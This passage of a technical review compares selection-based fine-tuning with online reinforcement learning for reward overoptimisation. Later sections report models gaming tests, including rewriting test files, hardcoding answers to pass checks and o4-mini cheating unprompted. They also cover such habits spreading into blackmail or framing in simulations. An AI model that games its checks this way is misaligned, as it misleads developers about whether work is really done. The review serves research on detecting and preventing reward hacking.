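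A newer method, described in *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), screens the answers themselves. It compares the model's internal state after higher- and lower-scoring answers to the same prompt. Each pair gives a direction of apparent improvement, and most directions in a batch are similar. When an answer's directions differ sharply from the majority, the method replaces it with another answer to that prompt. In tests on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with a learned reward for dialogue and a checkable one for mathematics, Zhou and colleagues report higher final performance and steadier training than with several alternatives, including a reward-shaping method called PAR. The advantage held when they deliberately corrupted some rewards.

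Critics reply that these controls work best on exploits somebody has already thought of. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0, a flattering one 1.5 and a padded one 1.8. A one-point length penalty lowers the padded answer to 0.8, so the flattering answer now scores highest. The developer's chart of answer length shows no problem while the policy learns to flatter. GEOALIGN does not need a description of the exploit, but it assumes that most of a batch is moving in a good direction. Once padded answers account for most of the high scores, GEOALIGN may treat a concise, accurate answer as an outlier and replace it.

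Rejection sampling has the same weakness, since it would also pick the flattering answer after the length penalty. Defenders of online training can fairly say that both methods need people to look for unfamiliar exploits, and that an online run can also pause for this. How often it pauses matters a great deal. A developer who reviewed Golubev and colleagues' agent after every tenth iteration would have had about ten chances to find a new exploit, but would have had to interrupt the run each time.

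## What head-to-head experiments with learned reward models found

How often a developer needs to interrupt a run depends on how quickly training makes the proxy reward diverge from the true one. Five papers offer evidence on this because each ran both selection and PPO against learned rewards. Dong and colleagues, Gulcehre and colleagues, and Mukobi and colleagues compared PPO with their own proposed selection methods. Gao and colleagues and Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared it with best-of-n sampling, in which the model never trains on the selected answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues also tested reward ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024).

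| Study | Task and policy | Selection method | Check on quality besides the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Dialogue, 7 billion parameters | RAFT | Human raters, GPT-4, a larger reward model |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | German–English translation, a small model | ReST | BLEU for both methods, human raters for ReST only |
| Mukobi and colleagues | Questions and dialogue, 7 billion | SuperHF | GPT-4 |
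| Gao and colleagues | Instructions, 1.2 and 6 billion | Best-of-n, no training | Gold reward model, 6 billion |
| Coste and colleagues | Instructions, 1.4 billion | Best-of-n, no training | Gold reward model, 7 billion |

### Higher scores for selection, against weak PPO runs

Training on selected answers reached a higher proxy reward than PPO in all three papers that tried it. Dong and colleagues' starting model scored 0.77 on held-out prompts. RAFT with 32 answers per prompt raised the score to 2.29, while PPO raised it to 2.08. The answers that people had preferred in the original dataset scored 1.87.

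Dong and colleagues updated every weight with RAFT, but doing the same with PPO required more memory than eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards had. They instead trained PPO through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. Adapters limit how the policy can change, which could have lowered PPO's reward, reduced its exploitation of the reward model, or both. The runs took similar computing time, about 7 hours for RAFT and 8.7 for the fastest PPO setting.

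Gulcehre and colleagues found a larger gap. On a scale of 0 to 100, their supervised translation model scored 70.9 and PPO reached 71.6. ReST reached 77.8 with one pool of samples and 83.1 with two. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because PPO used 24 million distinct samples, while ReST used 16 million with one pool and 32 million with two. PPO gained only 0.7 points over the supervised model, less than the 1.0 gained by training on the first pool without any filtering, so this PPO run barely optimised its reward.

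Mukobi and colleagues also struggled with PPO, spending months and hundreds of runs getting it to work acceptably. In their hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% ended with a higher reward than they started with, compared with 85% of the SuperHF runs. PPO's score was also worst with no KL penalty (−2.86) and best with a penalty of 0.2 (−1.85). A policy that exploits a reward model gets a high score from it, so the low score without a penalty suggests unstable training rather than exploitation.

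Selection worked with much less tuning in these experiments, which is a good reason for a small team to prefer it. The results provide little evidence about exploitation, because a PPO run that barely raises the proxy reward can't show what happens when PPO raises it a lot. The RAFT comparison is the most informative of the three on this question, since both methods improved the score substantially.

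### What people preferred

Dong and colleagues asked seven experts to compare answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. RAFT won 66 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 20. With GPT-4 as the judge, RAFT won 65, lost 32 and tied 3.

That PPO model had a KL penalty of 0.1. Another, with a penalty of 0.05, reached a higher proxy reward of 2.16. RAFT's lead among the human raters was smaller against this model, at 44 wins, 32 losses and 24 ties. If RAFT and this PPO model were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least that large about one time in five. GPT-4's ratings moved the other way, with RAFT's lead growing slightly to 69 wins and 28 losses.

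The raters also compared the RAFT model with a version that had drawn only 8 answers per prompt. The model that drew more answers won 40 to 24, with 36 ties, so raising the proxy reward from 2.14 to 2.29 seems to have improved the answers. The 8-answer model and the second PPO model had nearly the same proxy reward (2.14 and 2.16), which allows a rough comparison of RAFT and PPO at equal proxy reward. The stronger RAFT model beat the 8-answer model by 16 votes and the second PPO model by 12. That difference is meaningless with so few prompts, but there is no sign that people thought less of PPO's answers once the scores matched.

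The clearest evidence against selection in the ReST experiments came from human ratings. Gulcehre and colleagues had people rate translations from 0 to 6, then compared each ReST model's average with that of the supervised model. Every version of ReST did better than the supervised model, but the version with one Grow step was rated highest, even though the reward kept rising with further Grow steps. The second Grow step raised the proxy reward on the German–English data by 5.3 points, but judging by the human ratings, a developer should have stopped after the first.

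This fits the definition of overoptimisation, and it happened with selection done offline and the original human translations still in the training data. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute it to the reward model generalising less well as the policy changed. They also trained ReST with a different loss, which used a value model and penalised divergence from the supervised policy, and human raters scored its translations highly. However, the raters saw no translations from the PPO model, so the experiment cannot show whether PPO would have overoptimised sooner.

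Mukobi and colleagues evaluated SuperHF by having GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Starting from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model rated 1,508, SuperHF raised the rating to 1,527 and PPO lowered it to 1,444. With that gap, SuperHF would be expected to beat PPO in 62% of comparisons.

Direct comparisons among another set of eight models favoured PPO instead. PPO beat SuperHF 55% of the time when both started from an instruction-tuned model, and 69% of the time when both started from the original LLaMA. Neither figure is strong evidence, because 640 comparisons among eight models leave only about 23 for each pairing. The starting point may have mattered more than the algorithm. SuperHF from the instruction-tuned model had the highest rating of the eight, while SuperHF from the original LLaMA and both PPO models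 fell in rating. Mukobi and colleagues suspect that all three had overoptimised.

### Indirect signs of exploitation

Because human ratings are expensive, the three papers also used automatic measures to detect problems. Some of these measures are only loosely related to exploitation.

Dong and colleagues emphasised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. It rose from 3.78 to 4.03 under RAFT and to 4.16 under PPO. They measured it on answers that people had preferred in the dataset, not on what the trained models wrote, so it shows how much worse a model has become at predicting good answers. A model that flattered its users could still predict those answers well. Perplexity also did not match the human votes, because the PPO model that did better against RAFT had the worse perplexity, 4.47.

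By the paper's count, the average answer length grew from 145 to 156 under RAFT and fell to 128 under PPO. In the reward model's dataset, preferred answers averaged 154 and rejected ones 144, so the reward model may have learned to slightly favour longer answers. RAFT would then have exploited a bias that PPO didn't, and raters with the same bias would also have favoured RAFT. But length can't account for most of the reward gains, because PPO gained 1.3 points while shortening its answers, and RAFT with 8 answers per prompt gained nearly 1.4 points with an average length of 146.

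In the translation experiment, BLEU scores fell by nearly 8 points under PPO and did not change under ReST. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Gulcehre and colleagues saw the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking. They also mention that PPO can quickly learn to exploit BLEU itself, and a similar metric called BLEURT, in ways that make the translations worse.

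A fall in BLEU that large matters, but it doesn't fit the usual pattern of reward hacking, because the proxy reward rose by only 0.7 points. PPO may have made the translations worse for little gain in reward, or it may have moved towards paraphrases that share fewer words with the references. BLEU also didn't reflect ReST's problem, since it held steady while the human ratings and reward model scores differed on the second Grow step.

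For ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues chose a reward model that scores translations without a human reference, which they note makes it more vulnerable to hacking. When they tested it on artificial examples, repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score, regardless of the translation's quality. Its scores were also erratic for translations that people rated poorly, perhaps because it had learned mostly from good ones. When they drew 200 translations per sentence from a ReST model and kept the highest-scoring one, the reward reached its maximum of 1, above the score of the human references. Translations that outscore human ones may be excellent, but they may also score highly because of errors in the reward model.

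Mukobi and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to measure hacking, in two ways. The first uses METEOR, another translation metric, to measure how similar a model's answers to different prompts are, and it showed that SuperHF collapsed without its KL term. When they varied that term's weight over five random seeds, an instruction-tuned starting model kept its answers varied and its reward high over a wider range of weights than the original LLaMA did. METEOR similarity can't detect an exploit that takes a different form on each prompt, such as inventing a plausible source.

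For the second, GPT-4 rated how far an answer used needless niceties and platitudes to please a reward model, on a scale where 10 is best. SuperHF averaged 7.27, PPO 7.03, and Alpaca, the model both started from, 7.23. Each model's ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, roughly eight times the gap between SuperHF and PPO. The original LLaMA model had the worst average in the table, 5.50, although it had never trained on a reward and so had nothing to hack. The rating therefore seems to measure something closer to general quality, and it doesn't show that SuperHF hacked its reward less than PPO did.

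SuperHF also can't stand in for methods that select from a fixed set of samples, because its default run updated the model after every prompt, 2,048 times in all. SuperHF and PPO were both online and both trained adapters, so comparing them tests a supervised loss against PPO's loss.

### True reward as optimisation proceeds

Comparing finished models doesn't show when training begins to do harm, so Dong and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that tracked a stand-in for the true reward throughout training. This stand-in, the gold model, was their usual reward model, with 3 billion parameters. They trained two weaker proxies, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with RAFT using 16 answers per prompt.

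Both RAFT and PPO overoptimised. With the smallest proxy, RAFT's proxy and gold rewards peaked much higher than PPO's, but its gold reward fell considerably later in training. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's and the later decline was much milder. How far gold reward fell therefore depended heavily on the quality of the reward model, and repeated selection did not prevent the decline.

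This experiment comes closest to a direct test because it includes both repeated selection and a gold reward. Its results are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that selection is safe. They are also evidence against the claim that online training necessarily reaches a higher true reward, though PPO again trained only adapters. Dong and colleagues call the experiment an initial study and show the results as rescaled curves, without the policies' KL divergence. The gold model and the proxies probably learned from the same human comparisons, in which case the experiment also would not have revealed an error common to all of them.

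Gao and colleagues measured the whole rise and fall more precisely, for best-of-n and PPO. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n and PPO have different values of α and β, which also depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly losses offset them. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when tested up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

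Each method should stop where the gold reward peaks, which is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For PPO, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. PPO's gold reward therefore declines more gradually in proportion to how far the policy has moved.

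The table shows the gold reward calculated with invented coefficients (α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n; α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for PPO). The last column shows how many answers per prompt best-of-n needs to reach each divergence.

| KL from the starting model | Best-of-n | PPO | n required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.91 | 1,400 |
| 25 nats | 0.00 | 1.29 | 200 billion |

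In this example, best-of-n scores higher than PPO at 1 nat and at 6.25 nats, where best-of-n peaks. By 25 nats, best-of-n's gain has fallen back to zero, while PPO is still improving and doesn't peak until 106 nats, at 1.55. A comparison at 25 nats would make best-of-n look like the more exploitative method, but running best-of-n that far would take an impractical number of samples.

Comparing best-of-n sampling with PPO at equal KL divergence is misleading because their KL grows at such different rates. Doubling n, the number of samples per prompt, adds at most 0.69 nats. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

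The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward. Based on these curves, a developer would have chosen best-of-n for a small, reliable gain, or PPO for the best possible model, trying to stop at the peak.

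Their other results suggest that the reward model matters more than the policy. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold rewards under both methods, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

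Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### What reward ensembles changed

Coste and colleagues repeated this setup with openly available models and a more realistic flaw. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree about that often. They then trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways. The first is the average. The second is the lowest of the five scores. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

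R = mean − λ × variance.

If the five models score one answer 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another answer 1.2, the first has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2. Subtracting the variance multiplied by λ = 0.5 lowers the first answer's score to 1.08 and leaves the second at 1.2, so the second ranks higher.

In best-of-n sampling with an ensemble of reward models, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models eliminated overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, the largest value tested. Averaging the scores did not eliminate it when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

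The same two conservative ensemble methods that were enough to stop overoptimisation in best-of-n only reduced it in PPO. To eliminate it, Coste and colleagues had to combine them with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimising, and this larger penalty significantly lowered the final gold reward.

A likely reason is that PPO keeps changing the policy, so it has more chances to reach answers that all five reward models overrate. Averaging the models' scores also let PPO find answers on which the models disagreed. With noisy labels, this disagreement rose to about 2.5 times its initial level during training, but it rose only 20% when the score included a penalty for disagreement.

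The result supports the idea that PPO needs stronger safeguards as people normally use it, but it doesn't show that PPO exploits the reward model more at equal optimisation. Best-of-n stopped at a divergence of about 8.4 nats from the original model, while the plots of the PPO runs extend to 150. These figures are also on different scales, because Coste and colleagues calculated the first from n and estimated the second as half the average squared log-ratio of the trained and original models' probabilities. If a trained model were always e^10 times as likely as the original to write the answers it gives, the true divergence would be 10 nats, but this estimate would be 50.

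### From best-of-n to repeated fine-tuning

The two studies that measured true reward most carefully tested best-of-n sampling, not rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to select among an unchanged model's answers each time someone asks a question, whereas fine-tuning changes the model that generates the next round's answers.

That difference removes the main safeguard of best-of-n, which is the amount of sampling it requires. If fine-tuning copied the selected answers perfectly, eight rounds of best-of-32 would pass 25 nats with 256 answers per prompt, while a single round of best-of-n would need 200 billion.

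Fine-tuning reproduces best-of-n sampling imperfectly, and the experiments disagree about whether the fine-tuned model scores above or below it. Dong and colleagues' RAFT model ended well below the average proxy reward that the starting model could reach with best-of-32. Mukobi and colleagues' SuperHF model, trained from an instruction-tuned starting point, ended significantly above best-of-16. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve would therefore overstate the optimisation for RAFT and understate it for SuperHF, so it is a fair guide to a single cautious round of fine-tuning at most.

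### An experiment that could separate the three views

None of the five papers compares repeated selection with a well-tuned online run on equal terms while tracking the true reward. Such an experiment would give both methods the same starting model, prompts, proxy reward model and number of tuning runs, and would train all the weights under each. A gold model that neither method uses would measure the true reward. If PPO or GRPO failed to raise the proxy reward about as far as selection did, the researchers would have to fix that before comparing true rewards.

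Comparing RAFT with GRPO alone would still change two things at once, the age of the answers and the way training weights them. Four versions would separate these:

| | New answers before every update | New answers once a round |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the best answer only | Selection run online, similar to SuperHF | RAFT |
| Weight all answers by their advantage | GRPO | GRPO on a fixed batch, with importance ratios |

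Fixed samples might be the main reason for any reduction in exploitation. If the main reason were instead training only on the best answers, an online run could get the same protection by doing that too. The researchers would save checkpoints throughout each run and estimate each one's KL divergence in the same way. They could then plot gold reward against proxy reward, KL divergence and computing time, instead of choosing one basis for comparison in advance.

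Planting a flaw in the proxy reward would make exploitation easier to measure than using a gold reward alone. The researchers could add a small bonus for a harmless phrase that the starting model uses in one answer in 1,000. Since the phrase doesn't improve quality, its frequency at each checkpoint would directly measure how far the policy has exploited the bonus. Repeating the runs with a large bonus would test whether methods that use only the ranking of answers behave differently from those that use the size of the reward.

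The three views predict different results. If selection limits exploitation, it should keep a higher gold reward than online training at equal proxy reward, even after ten or more rounds. If repeated selection ends up exploiting the reward model as much as online training does, that gap should close as the rounds accumulate. If online training is worth its risk, its gold reward should peak higher than selection's, and the developer should be able to recognise that peak without access to the gold model.

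People would also have to judge answers from several checkpoints, because a gold model can share the proxy's mistakes. An 80% chance of detecting a 55-to-45 preference requires about 780 comparisons, excluding ties. Dong and colleagues' test had 100 comparisons, which is enough for an 80% chance only if the preference is about 64 to 36 or stronger.

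## What happens when exploits pass the filter, and whether inspection catches them

Rejection sampling produces a file, so people can also check the answers before a model trains on them. None of the head-to-head experiments tested how much protection this gives. The protection depends on how few bad examples can do harm and whether a reader would notice that few.

### Programs that only pass the tests

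Developers often filter code by running tests, then train the model on the programs that pass. Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 9 and 13. A program that gives the right answer for those three numbers and "not prime" for everything else passes all three tests, so the filter keeps it. Supervised training then makes the model more likely to write programs like it.

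The number of test-gaming programs in the file depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. In this example, the model games the tests in 1% of its attempts at every task.

| Task | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Gamed share of the kept programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Medium | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Hard | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Beyond the model | 0% | 1% | 100% |

With 64 attempts at one task of each kind, about 5% of the kept programs are exploits. If the developer keeps at most 10 programs per task, as ReST-EM does, the share rises to about 11%, because most of the programs the cap removes are honest solutions to the easy task.

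Within one task, a pass/fail filter doesn't prefer the exploit to an honest solution, since both score 1. The exploit's share can still grow, because each update changes how the model handles every task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when this happens in online training. They sort answers into correct ones (G), errors that the test accepts (H) and answers that it rejects (N). Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would move to make each group more likely, and let q be the share of errors among accepted answers. Then q grows exactly when

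(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, a model that makes more use of the tests may write more correct programs, and many more programs tailored to the tests. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so an exploit that is already common tends to keep spreading. The derivation assumes that the test accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. The condition also applies to the first updates in each round of supervised training on all passing answers, because those updates follow the same gradient.

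Mathematics has a milder version of the problem. A solution can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, and a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept it, even though the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Lucky guesses also pass. On a problem with four answer options, 32 random guesses produce about eight "correct" solutions with worthless reasoning. But bad reasoning reaches the right answer only some of the time, so selection favours sound reasoning, whereas code that games the tests always passes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proxy and true rewards nearly coincide when a program checks the final answers to mathematics problems.

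Tasks that ask for a general rule are more vulnerable to exploits. Moya and colleagues cite research on models that had to infer a rule from labelled examples. After online training, the models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. The checker accepted these answers because it only tested whether they labelled the given examples correctly.

### How about 187 exploits affected later training

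Khalifa and colleagues built a small coding task to measure what happens when exploits get through a filter. The model must combine a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the problem and the model's solution, and another holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by changing the test or the problem. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, shows whether the model really solved the problem.

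Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were exploits. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. They trained smaller models on the solutions that passed for five epochs, then on new problems with GRPO, using the test result and a basic formatting score as the reward.

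After the supervised stage, the models hardly ever exploited the test. But under GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the exploit within 100 steps, and by the final evaluation it exploited the test on 96% of problems. The same model did not learn the exploit when GRPO started without the supervised stage. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the file and repeated both stages, the exploit rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems without exploiting the test, more than with any other remedy they tried.

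Llama-3.1-8B, however, almost never exploited the test, even after training on the same file, and several smaller models stayed below 20%. Two of the eight models learned to exploit the test through GRPO alone. In another experiment, on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the file at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Higher shares led to earlier exploitation, but 5% was enough to start it in most cases.

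The examples also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a model that had learned to cheat through GRPO alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

This experiment differs from ordinary rejection sampling because a stronger model wrote the examples. A model that never cheats on its own would add no exploits to its own training data. But the filter was standard, and the result undermines the use of pauses between rounds to test the model for exploits. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the supervised stage would have found almost nothing wrong.

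### Whether exploitation spreads to other tasks

Fine-tuning on selected samples can teach a model to exploit tasks unlike those it trained on, even without online reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Behavior Can Generalize Across Tasks* used expert iteration, which is repeated fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of tasks that rewarded exploits such as flattery. The model's exploit rate then rose 2.6-fold on held-out tasks, which allowed different and more serious exploits.

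How a model produces its samples may also affect what it learns. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), GPT-4o-mini reflected on its earlier attempts before trying again, and the highest-scoring answers became training data. This may have made the model more likely to learn to game its tasks than ordinary expert iteration would have.

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, trained models on a deliberately collected set of simple conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its answers are scored. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the tendency spread to new tasks, including more realistic ones. Some of the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scores. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Most of the examples in that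 dataset were exploits, so we can infer little from it about a file in which 1% are.

Online training can have the same effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B about possible exploits, then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. As the model began to exploit the tests, it also scored worse in simulated situations where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Its scores did not change this way in runs where it never learned the exploits. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, another attempt to reproduce the effect with online training, found it in only some runs.

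The ideal experiment would use expert iteration and PPO to train the same model on the same exploitable tasks, then measure how far the behaviour spread. Yudelson and Ivanov came closest to this when they trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, with online reinforcement learning on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks. Both models learned to exploit their rewards and did so more often on unfamiliar tasks, but showed essentially no broader misalignment. The same models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code.

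The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't establish that supervised training is more dangerous. The supervised runs used insecure code from a ready-made dataset, while the online runs used exploits the models had found themselves. Rejection sampling combines a supervised loss with the model's own answers, so neither result shows how far an exploit would spread under it. Yudelson and Ivanov also warn that their online training may have been too weak or too short to produce the effect.

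The instructions in the training examples can matter as much as the exploits. When Jose and Stastny added an instruction saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to exploit them, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to do so. Someone who reads only the answers would see the same exploits with or without the instruction.

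### Learning to exploit from honest answers

Removing every exploit from the training data may not be enough to prevent exploitation. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for tasks that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. An instruction encouraged the model to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per task and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples, each containing the model's reasoning and a program that ignored the incorrect test.

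The model exploited the tests less after training on honest answers with the encouraging instruction still in place. When the researchers removed the instruction from the training examples, the model exploited the tests significantly more on new tasks from the same collection than it had before training.

The reasoning in the examples probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the incorrect test but wrote an honest program. Training on these examples without the instruction teaches a model to think about the tests unprompted, and it sometimes acts on those thoughts.

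The effect depends on how often a model cheated before training. Training on the same kind of examples increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than leaving it in. The researchers found the effect in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models exploit rewards today. They also didn't train on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

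The problem could arise whenever a developer uses a special prompt to get better samples and then leaves that prompt out of the training data, as STaR does with its hints. It doesn't arise in a method like RAFT, which samples and trains on the same prompts.

An even less visible route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They told a model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, but a second copy of the model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference. If a tendency to exploit rewards could spread the same way, no reader could find it in the text.

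Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in open models. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, and it also depended on the adapter's rank, which determines how much the adapter can change the model. In one test, the chance that a Qwen model named the wolf when asked its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The rank-32 figure was 12.9% without the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training.

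This makes hidden transfer a small concern for rejection sampling that updates every weight, as RAFT did. It matters more to developers who train adapters on samples from a model given special instructions. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies there.

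Jose and Stastny found another case in which harmless-looking text had a bad effect later. Before GRPO, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploiting rewards as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described such exploits favourably, even when challenged. After GRPO, these models had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to exploit rewards without training on the documents. Jose and Stastny had hoped the training would keep later exploitation from turning into wider misbehaviour, as the instruction had.

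### How to audit a selected set

The discarded answers are a good starting point for an audit, because comparing them with the selected answers shows what the selection favours. A RAFT round with n = 32 produces 65,536 answers and selects 2,048. A phrase that appears in 0.1% of all the answers appears in about 66 of them. About two of those should be selected if the phrase doesn't affect the reward, and about 65 if the reward model always ranks answers with the phrase first. A program can make this comparison for every common phrase, as well as for length, headings, lists and references to tests, before anyone reads the answers.

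Counting catches an exploit only if the developer counts something the exploit changes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that learned to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. The checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model padded its lists. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The number of citations moved well outside the normal range early in training, but the word count stayed normal, so a check on length alone would have missed the padding.

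A second reward model can find answers that the first may have overrated. The selected answers' lead over the discarded ones will usually be smaller on the second model's scores, because some of the original lead was luck, so a modest drop is not a sign of exploitation. Individual disagreements are more useful. If the second model ranks 40 of the 2,048 selected answers below the average discarded answer to the same prompt, somebody should read those 40 first. The two models should be trained on different comparisons, preferably by different annotators, since they may otherwise make the same mistakes.

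The developer should also not use the second model to select answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that in online training, a monitor whose verdict counts towards the reward becomes part of an imperfect reward. Likewise, if the second model helps filter the answers, selection favours whatever both models overrate, and the developer needs a third evaluator to detect it.

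People then need to read a random sample. If a share p of the answers in the file are exploits, the chance that 300 random answers contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.99%, so a reader who finds no exploits in the sample can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the answers are exploits. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers read. The table also covers the case where the reader recognises only half of the exploits. The reading times assume short answers that take about 23 seconds each.

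| Answers read, no exploits found | Upper bound if the reader recognises every exploit | Upper bound if the reader recognises half | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 38 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 6.3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 19 hours |

If inspection finds no exploits in a sample of 300 answers from a RAFT file of 2,048, the file could still contain as many as 18, or about 0.9%. That bound is only slightly below the 1.2% that led to near-total exploitation in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, and they did not test smaller shares. It also applies only to the inspected file, so later rounds can still multiply any exploits that remain.

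Inspection would probably have found exploits in Khalifa and colleagues' file. A random sample of 300 examples would have had a 97% chance of containing at least one, and a rewritten test is easy to recognise. But deleting the three or four exploits in a typical sample would have left more than 180 in the file. Reading is mainly useful for revealing a kind of exploit, which a program can then search for. Here, comparing the test and problem files before and after the model edited them would have caught every exploit.

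The statistical bound requires a random sample, but targeted reading often finds more exploits. Suppose a file of 2,000 programs contains 20 exploits, all among the 200 programs for tasks that the model rarely passes. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of them, while reading those 200 programs would find all 20. Tasks for which only one or two attempts passed are a good place to start, because a genuine solution is least likely there.

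A language model can read the whole file, but people still need to check its work. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used a language model to judge which programs were honest. One of the researchers then read many of the examples, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three exploits the judge had missed, a noticeable number for a set of only 146 examples.

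Her search also shows why the audit should cover the reasoning and the prompts used for sampling. A reader checking only for dishonest programs would have approved the final 146 examples. But in a random sample of ten, the researcher rated two as suspicious and one as borderline because of what the model wrote before its program. It is harder to decide whether such reasoning should disqualify an honest answer, because deleting the reasoning removes the visible warning and may leave the tendency behind it in place.

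### Reading online answers before or after the update

Developers can also log and read the answers from an online run. Moya and colleagues prove that a log containing only prompts, answers and test results looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or include errors. Telling the difference requires further information about which answers are correct. The same is true of a file of selected answers, so neither method has an advantage until a person or an independent check judges the answers.

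An automatic check can run before each online update. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' remedies, the model lost part of its reward whenever it passed by tampering with a file. The penalty brought the exploit rate below 20% while honest performance kept improving. The largest penalty also reduced exploitation on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Filtering the supervised training data worked better but required checking the true answers, whereas the penalty required only a program that detects edited files, running throughout training.

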